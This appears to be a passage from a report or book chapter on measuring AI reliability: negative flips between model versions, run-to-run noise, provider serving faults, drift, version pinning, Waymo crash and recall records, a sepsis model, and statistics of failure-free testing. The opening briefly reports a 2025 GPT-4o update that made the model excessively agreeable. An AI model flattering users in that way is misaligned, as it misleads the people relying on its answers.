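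Outsiders find it harder to tell a new model from a change in serving, because both can happen under one product name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, which the company reversed within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

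### Counting what an update breaks

Suppose an update raises a system's accuracy from 90% to 92%. The total could hide the following changes.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 87% | 3% | 90% |
| Old version wrong | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Total | 92% | 8% | 100% |

The update gained 5% of cases and lost 3%. The lost cases are negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues, who studied updates to image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), defined the negative flip rate as their share of all N cases:

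$$\text{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\text{old version right on case } i \text{ and new version wrong}\big]$$

Here it is 3%. Some later researchers divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 3/90, or 3.3%. The two figures are close here but differ more when the old version was weak, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

The accuracy scores only set limits on the flip rate. Gains minus losses must equal two points, and losses can't exceed the 8% of cases that the new version gets wrong. So the update might have broken nothing, or it might have broken 8% of cases and fixed 10%. The flip rate matters because people adapt to a system's weaknesses. A clinic that has learned to double-check the old version's bad cases has no reason to check the 3% that only the new version gets wrong.

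### Flips that happen by chance

Running each version once will also produce negative flips when nothing has changed. System A from the first section succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task. If a tester runs it twice independently, 9% of tasks (0.9 × 0.1) will appear to go from right to wrong, and another 9% from wrong to right. The 3% of losses in the example above might therefore include real damage or none.

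For a system with success probability p_t on task t, the expected rate of chance flips from solved to unsolved is the average of p_t(1 − p_t), which is the within-task variance from earlier. It is zero for system B and was about 0.11 for the coding agent DeepSWE-preview. If that agent were run twice with no update in between, about 11% of tasks would go from solved to unsolved, or roughly a third of the tasks it solved the first time.

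A simple control is to run the old version twice and count the cases whose results flip between the two runs. If more results flip between the old and new versions, that suggests a real change. Identifying which cases changed, however, takes many runs of each case. If the old version gets a case right in nine runs out of ten and the new version in six, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two versions were equally reliable on that case.

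Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each on old and new versions of two small open-weight models. He borrowed a method from clinical psychology that tests whether a patient's change in score is larger than the measurement error. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose only 2.8 points, from 44.9% to 47.7%, but by his criterion performance changed on 28% of the questions, improving on 306 and worsening on 254.

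His criterion is lenient for some questions. It uses one level of measurement error for the whole test, so a change of two runs in ten counts as reliable. A question that both versions get right half of the time would show a change that large by chance about 50% of the time. But most of the Qwen changes were far bigger, with a median of nine runs in ten. If a question's success probability had stayed the same, the probability of a difference that large would be at most about 4 in 100,000, so changes of that size were almost certainly real.

 

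Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that the 254 losses did not exceed what shuffling could produce. The shuffle appears to test only whether gains outnumber losses, because swapping the labels on a question whose result changed turns a loss into a gain but still leaves the two versions with different results. The finding therefore doesn't show that the losses are noise.

Single runs were a poor substitute for ten runs. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli compared his ten-run results with one run of each version at temperature 0. Of the 329 questions that appeared to change in the single runs, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did change reliably. The paper elsewhere gives a higher count of changed questions for Llama, so these figures are less certain than those for Qwen. Losses also varied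 by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 got worse at law, although both improved overall.

### Attempts to prevent or predict the losses

Developers can train a new version to keep the old one's right answers. Researchers at Apple did this in *MUSCLE* (2024) by adding a small trained component, called an adapter, to the new model. The adapter cut negative flips, the cases where the new version gets wrong what the old one got right, by 40% for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The cut was only 1% to 5% where the new version was much better than the old, as with Phi 1 and Phi 1.5. When the old model solved just 3.4% of maths problems, and so had few right answers to keep, the adapter lowered the new model's accuracy.

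Another approach is to predict which cases an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five updates within families of open-weight models. All five raised average accuracy, by 4 to 20 points, but on one set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved. Sheng and Lu ran each version once, so some of these failures may be near-ties that Cacioli's repeated runs would discount.

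They tested several warning signs, including low confidence in the new model and a large difference between the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text. No sign worked best on every task. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while differences between versions helped more often on code and hard maths. The task is harder in practice because an operator doesn't know which of the old answers were right. Without that information, confidence on the main multiple-choice test ranked a broken case above another case only 59% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

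Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. Only one of the three examples they describe showed a clear net gain, of three problems (1.8 points) on a 164-problem test. The old version repairs some flips but also fails on cases that the new version had fixed.

### Updates to commercial models in 2026

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) included much newer commercial models. They asked each model to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and counted a grade as right if it matched a human's exactly. They kept the prompt the same and changed only the model version.

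The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of grades from right to wrong. With the same prompt, the change from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini did this to 28.0% of grades. That 28.0% must be a share of all grades, although Yu and colleagues describe it as over a quarter of the older model's correct grades. Accuracy fell from between 56% and 60%, depending on the data, to between 36% and 39%, which means that more than a third of the correct grades were lost. If 28.0% is a share of all grades, the loss was nearly half.

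When Yu and colleagues used a different prompt, which breaks the judgement into a list of questions, accuracy rose slightly with the same update, so GPT-5 mini is not a weaker model in general. Even then, 11.5% of grades went from right to wrong. A prompt tuned to one version can work badly with the next, and average accuracy under one prompt doesn't predict the result under another.

Yu and colleagues checked for chance variation by running the Gemini models three times, and accuracy barely changed. But flips in opposite directions cancel out in average accuracy, so part of the 2.3% could still be noise. The 28.0% is much too large to be explained by noise, given the fall in accuracy. Developers also use models like these to grade other AI systems, so a change in the grader can raise or lower a system's score even when the system hasn't changed.

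### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Public interest in the subject largely began with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. In the best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved greatly. Many readers took the drop as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

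Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers and concluded that the models were mostly guessing, with the March version of GPT-4 favouring "prime" and the June version "composite". They also found that programming scores had apparently declined because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly. The test had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

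The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised version of the study, which used equal numbers of primes and composites. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on that test, so the criticism fits the June result well but the much higher March result less well. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version following instructions to reason step by step less often. The model may still have had the ability but not used it with that prompt.

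A new prompt can restore a model's earlier behaviour but not a missing ability, so the distinction matters when choosing a remedy. It matters less to a company whose program runs the model's code automatically, because that program stops working when the formatting changes, however good the code is.

Chance variation can't explain a fall of 33 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues found rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when they measured how often the same version gave a different answer on a repeat. It also describes a 2026 experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

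### Faults in how companies serve a model

A provider can also degrade a model without meaning to change it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when the company's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers increased the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached every platform by 18 September.

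The second fault was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. From 25 August to 2 September, a few users who asked a question in English got Thai characters in the middle of the answer. The third appeared when new code for choosing tokens exposed an old fault in a compiler (the software that translates code for the chips). The compiler fault sometimes excluded the most probable token, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The fault had stayed hidden until engineers removed a workaround from December 2024.

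Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the test scores were noisy. Even if the first fault had ruined every request it touched, it would have lowered an average score by at most 0.8 points in its first weeks, whereas scores for an unchanged agent in the software experiment described earlier varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to one cause.

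Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026, this time with the software around the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints to three changes, none of which affected customers who used the models directly through the company's programming interface (API).

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users disagreed, and the company restored the old setting on 7 April.
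- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the company's explanation that a bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. This reduced the quality of code, and the company withdrew it on 20 April.

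Each change reached different users at different times, so Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds than the public, the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the new instruction. Anthropic says it will now have more staff use the public build and will run broader tests on each model whenever it changes these instructions.

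Providers also make deliberate changes without announcing them. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in the first days after Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic applied hidden restrictions to some questions about language model research, to stop rivals from using the model to build their own. The restrictions could alter an answer without the user knowing why. Anthropic withdrew them on 10 June 2026 and admitted it had been wrong not to tell users.

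### Watching from outside

Company accounts cover only the problems that a company finds and chooses to publish. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for outsiders to look for changes in a model. The method sends the model the letter "x" every hour and records the probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens. The probabilities fluctuate slightly for the reasons Thinking Machines described, so the method compares the averages from one day with those from the next. Hourly checks of one model cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method based on test questions.

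Researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per service per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because anyone can download the original. They found none on OpenAI's 19 services. Two providers replied to questions but declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

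No one confirmed the 37 changes, so some may be false alarms, although the researchers set a high threshold. The method also doesn't show whether a change made the answers better, worse or just slightly different. It requires access to the probabilities, which only 23% of the services that responded on one large marketplace provided.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that last requirement by searching for prompts on which the two most likely next tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Such near-ties also make repeated runs diverge. A tiny change in the model can alter which token comes out, so the text alone is enough to detect the change.

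### Drift in the world

A model can also become less accurate while its developer and provider leave it alone. The effect on its error rate has two parts. If regime r has share w_r and error rate e_r at first, and w′_r and e′_r later, then

$$E'-E=\sum_r (w'_r-w_r)\,e_r+\sum_r w'_r\,(e'_r-e_r)$$

A model's overall error can rise because the mix of cases changes or because cases of the same kind become harder. Suppose a bank's fraud detector is wrong on 1% of payments in shops and 4% of payments online, and that 20% of payments are online. Its overall error is 1.6%. A year later, 40% of payments are online, and criminals have found a new trick that raises the online error to 6%. The overall error is now 3.0%. The changed mix accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the increase, and the new trick for the other 0.8. The bank could have predicted the first part from its old test results, but it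 needs newly labelled payments to discover the second.

Vela and colleagues measured how common such decline is in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They trained four standard kinds of model, from simple regression to neural networks, on each of 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. Each model learned from a year of data and then made predictions for later and later dates without retraining. Performance declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

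The 91% is the share of combinations that got worse, not a measure of how much worse they got. How the models declined is more useful for planning maintenance. Some lost accuracy gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. Different kinds of model trained on the same data could also degrade differently, so an operator can't infer a safe interval between checks from the data alone.

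The flight-delay programs described earlier are a more recent example. They lost most of their gain on the next year's flights. Language models wrote the programs, but the programs themselves were conventional prediction models.

### Keeping one version in place

Many providers let customers request a specific dated version of a model, a practice called version pinning, so that the model doesn't change without notice. A customer can run the old and new versions side by side, count how many of its own cases change result, and switch when the new version performs well enough. Pinning also keeps earlier test results useful, since they would lose much of their value after an update.

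Using a dated model name doesn't keep constant everything that affects the output. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each, between March and May 2026. Every reply included a code that, according to OpenAI's documentation, identifies the configuration of its servers. The four dated versions returned between 37 and 163 different codes each, and no code accounted for more than 19% of the replies.

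OpenAI doesn't publicly explain what a changed code means, so this doesn't show that the answers changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues had monitored one of the same dated versions from June to December 2025 and detected no change in its probabilities. Many of the differences between configurations may therefore be harmless, though the two studies cover different months. The changed codes do show that a customer can't use them to confirm that today's system is the one an auditor tested.

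Pinning would not have protected customers from Anthropic's 2025 faults either, because those arose in the servers, not the model. A company can avoid most such problems by running an open-weight model on its own machines and keeping the software unchanged as well. It then has to maintain the system itself and gives up models that are available only as a service.

No form of pinning helps with drift, because a fixed model becomes more outdated as the world changes. The operator eventually has to retrain or replace it, and some regulators now approve such planned changes in advance. The new version may correct errors caused by drift, but it can also introduce negative flips, so the operator has to compare the two versions case by case before switching.

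## Records of AI systems in use

Once a system is in service, its operator can count failures on real demands instead of test cases. Nobody has to guess the operational profile, because each kind of case occurs at its true frequency in real use. But someone has to notice and record each failure, and know how many demands the system handled over the same period. Driverless taxis have one of the best public records. Their operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and one company also publishes its mileage.

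### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with no human driver. By the end of June 2026, it had logged 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and counts every crash, regardless of fault.

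| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

These figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers. Waymo calculates confidence intervals for its crash rates with the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. For a count of three, the 95% interval is 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure is exact, this interval corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. The range for crashes with any injury is narrower, 79% to 85%, because there were more of them, about 183.

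The results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance (e^−1.9) of having none. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, so the evidence there is much stronger.

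The reduction has not shrunk as the miles have accumulated. Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025). Later updates from Waymo put the reduction at 92% after 170 million miles and, in June 2026, at 94% after 220 million. Each update includes the miles of the earlier ones, so they aren't independent confirmations.

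Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and seven that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. But it had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, a reduction of only 48%. These collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The comparison ignores fault, so it doesn't show how often the Waymo car was the one in front.

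### Objections to the human benchmark

The human figures come from police reports, which miss some crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of them go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes have no such correction, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.

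Another objection is that the benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive person deciding whether to take a driverless taxi would want a comparison with drivers like themselves. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on traffic as it is now, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

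Waymo can answer part of the objection with insurance data. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent car models. So the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference. However, the study doesn't separate careful drivers from careless ones, so it doesn't answer that part of the objection.

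The benchmark also accounts for location better than driving conditions. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars actually drive. It can't do the same for time of day, because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages. Crashes are more common late at night, so the comparison understates the taxis' advantage if they do a larger share of their driving then than humans do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share. None of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

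Another complaint is that driverless taxis often travel empty between rides, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo seems to answer this well by pointing out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which they deployed fell by the same 82%.

The difference in injury crashes would disappear only if the estimated human rate were more than five times too high, and these objections seem unlikely to add up to an error that large. They do make the exact percentage uncertain. Whether there is a difference in deaths is also unsettled, since Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

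### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then driving on while children were still getting on or off.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault began with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to get out of the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so the update produced a negative flip, in the terms used earlier, but the cars' crash record did not show it.

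On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), after a media report that a car in Atlanta had stopped at a side street, then driven around the front of a bus, close to students who were getting off. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and sent a fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

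Because the cars hit nothing, these failures don't add to the crash rates. They also look rare per mile, because most miles contain no stopped school bus. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so 12 citations in seven weeks is less than one per million miles. If the cars met 600 stopped school buses in that time, they failed at 2% of them, but if they met 60,000, they failed at 0.02%. The recall report doesn't give the number of encounters. It also doesn't give the true number of failures, since police don't see every violation.

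The school bus incidents continued after the fix. On 24 November 2025, NHTSA wrote to Waymo about 19 cases documented by the Austin school district, which had asked the company to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district complained that the software updates weren't working.

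The August fault was in the driving software, but a case on 12 January 2026 resulted from human error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. A school district's count of violations doesn't distinguish the two causes, and each needs its own repair.

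Five human drivers passed the same bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo looked at figures on how often people do this, but the recall report doesn't include them. Its cars may be no worse than people at this task, but nobody outside the company can tell without those figures. Even so, a parent would have good reason to object to a fleet that repeats one mistake wherever the same circumstances come up.

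In November 2026, the regulator began examining whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026) states that most of the incidents reported in its investigation came after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

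Both arguments rely only on incident counts. The period after the fix was far longer than the period before it, and Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if each encounter had become safer. The months without citations, meanwhile, include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The later incidents show that the fix didn't end the problem. To find out how much it helped, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it.

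### Water, roadworks and police officers

Other recalls in 2026 concerned conditions that are also rare in ordinary driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. On faster roads, the software could slow down and then drive into standing water. The interim remedy was to update the maps and tighten the weather limits on where the cars could go (NHTSA, 2026).

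Waymo also restricted freeway driving because its software could let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). In November, California barred the company's cars from freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the company filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and another, following a collision, for intersections where a police officer directs traffic.

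In the flood and freeway cases, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain while engineers worked on the software. Narrowing the domain works only after someone has recognised the bad cases, as with system B in the earlier comparison. The published comparison leaves out freeways, so its 82% figure gives no information about the construction zones.

### Three cars of the same model

Using one crash rate for a whole fleet assumes that its cars are interchangeable. Cummings and Bauchwitz checked that assumption for driver assistance in *Safety Implications of Variability in Autonomous Driving Assist Alerting* (2021) by putting three Tesla Model 3 cars through the same tests. With driver assistance, a person stays responsible and the car warns them if they stop paying attention. The warnings and the driving behaviour varied significantly between cars and between runs of the same car. Some warnings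 to a driver with no hands on the wheel came late, which Cummings and Bauchwitz thought was probably due to variation in the car's computer vision.

Three cars are a very small sample, and their software is long out of date, so we can't infer from the tests how a current Tesla behaves. But the tests do suggest that trying one car once can mislead a tester, just as running an agent once can.

### A sepsis alarm in hospital

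Few hospitals have data on their software comparable to Waymo's mileage data. A hospital that buys a prediction model may have only the developer's figures. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 (random guessing scores 0.5).

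In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alarm threshold they chose, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the stays with an alert, compared with 7% of all stays, so the model did better than chance. Staff would still have had to look into about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis.

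Epic objected that hospitals tune the model before they use it and that the study had left this step out. In 2022, Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals first train it on their own patients' data, so the 2021 figures don't describe the current product. Local training makes sense where patients differ, but it gives each hospital its own version, which makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence of how the model will perform at another.

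### Counts without exposure

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. A list of such incidents can help engineers find causes, but calculating a failure rate also requires the exposure, which is the number of miles, hours, patients or other demands over which the failures occurred.

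Recalls of medical AI have the same limitation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices authorised in the US and found 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before release missed faults that soon appeared in use. But the share of devices recalled doesn't measure how often they fail per patient. A device with no recall may be safe, or it may be rarely used, or its mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

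Even when exposure, such as miles driven, is known, two rates can be compared only if they count the same thing. The US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. A fleet operator counts each of its own cars that crashes. Dividing that count by the fleet's miles and comparing the result with national crashes per mile makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

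Pan and colleagues show how much exposure can matter with records from four companies that tested self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The events are disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode, not crashes. They modelled the number of events N for company m in month t as

$$N_{mt}\sim\text{Poisson}\big(x_{mt}\,e^{\alpha_m+\beta_m t}\big)$$

where x is the number of miles driven that month. The constant α sets the company's starting rate per mile, and β sets how fast the rate changes. If β is −0.07, for example, the rate falls by about 7% a month.

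| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | Dispersion φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | 1.12 |

By count, Waymo was the worst of the four and Pony AI the best. Per mile, Waymo was the best.

The last column deals with a different problem, the clustering of failures. φ estimates the ratio of a count's variance to its mean, which is 1 in a Poisson model. If events always came in pairs, and the number of pairs followed a Poisson distribution, the count of events would have twice the mean and four times the variance of the number of pairs. φ would then be 2, roughly what Pan and colleagues found for Waymo. Real clusters are less regular. A month of bad weather, a new route or a faulty release can each cause a run of failures, and a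 fault in shared software affects every car that meets the same situation.

Clustered events carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so Pan and colleagues multiply the standard error of β by √φ. Their estimate of β for Waymo was −0.021, and the correction raised its standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. The weak evidence of improvement could then easily be due to chance, and they conclude that it would have been right to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear. The correction does not explain why the events cluster. Disengagements are also an imperfect sign of danger, because a car can do something hazardous without anyone taking over.

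Waymo's current confidence intervals for crashes also assume that crashes are independent. If its injury crashes clustered as much as those disengagements did, the range for the reduction would widen only slightly, from 79–85% to about 78–86%. Clustering would matter more for an estimate based on only three serious crashes.

No comparable records exist for AI agents. Pan and colleagues say that registries of agent incidents are good for finding similar cases but can't be used to calculate failure rates. They want developers to log hours of work or calls to software tools, as car companies log miles. Each entry would also need to include the model and tool versions, so that an analyst could tell whether a repair had worked.

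### New versions and unfamiliar conditions

A field record describes the versions that produced it. Waymo pools all its releases because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group to measure. Researchers often do the same when studying other vehicle safety technologies. But pooling can hide a bad release. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about eight weeks, or about 16 million of the 271 million miles. If it had also doubled the rate of injury crashes, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles.

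Waymo tests each new release against its own criteria before approving it, and uses the crash record only later, to check whether those criteria are any good. A long run of safe releases reasonably supports some trust in this process, but Waymo also put the August 2025 release on the roads under it.

The record also doesn't cover conditions that the cars have never encountered. A company can plan for an obvious one such as snow, but many others are individually so rare that nobody would think to list them. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd situation, each of which occurs on average once every 100 million miles. After 271 million miles, the chance that the fleet has never encountered a particular one is e^−2.71, or about 7%, so roughly 66 of the thousand would still be new to it. The cars would encounter one of those about every 1.5 million miles, which is two or three times a week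 at four million miles a week. Each time, there would be no earlier case from which to predict what the software will do.

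## How much testing a reliability claim needs

A fleet of self-driving cars can go years without encountering a situation that would make it fail, so a record with no failures never proves that the failure rate is zero. It does limit how high the rate can plausibly be, but showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as much failure-free testing.

### What a run without failures can show

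Suppose a system fails on each demand independently with probability p. The chance that it gets through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p needs enough demands to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{p}$$

The last step uses the approximations ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands therefore takes about 3,000 consecutive failure-free trials. For a system that works continuously, hours replace demands. Showing that such a system meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of testing on one unit.

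Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once during the test, the number of trials needed rises to about 4,700, and with two failures it rises to about 6,300. A system that only just meets the target will usually fail the test, since it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system must fail no more than about once in 28,500 demands, which is about 28 times better than the target.

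The 95% is the chance that the test rejects a design that fails at exactly the rate p. If a developer submitted 100 such designs, about five would pass. The probability that a design that passed is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test, which the formula leaves out.

### Three classic calculations

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of reasoning to computers that control aircraft and reactors. The two NASA researchers assumed that a program is equally likely to fail on every input and that testers run it under real operating conditions. Their example target was one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single unit, or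 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

They also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate how much a program improves as developers repair faults during testing. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years. Each fault takes longer to find than the one before because the remaining faults rarely show up.

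In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which treats the failure rate itself as uncertain and updates beliefs about it as evidence comes in. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a constant failure rate λ and treats all values as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

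$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(t_0+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda}=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

So a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year. An observer would need to see about a billion hours without failure before the chance of failure in the next hour fell to one in a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites both Littlewood and Strigini and the guidance in an international safety standard as accepting that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

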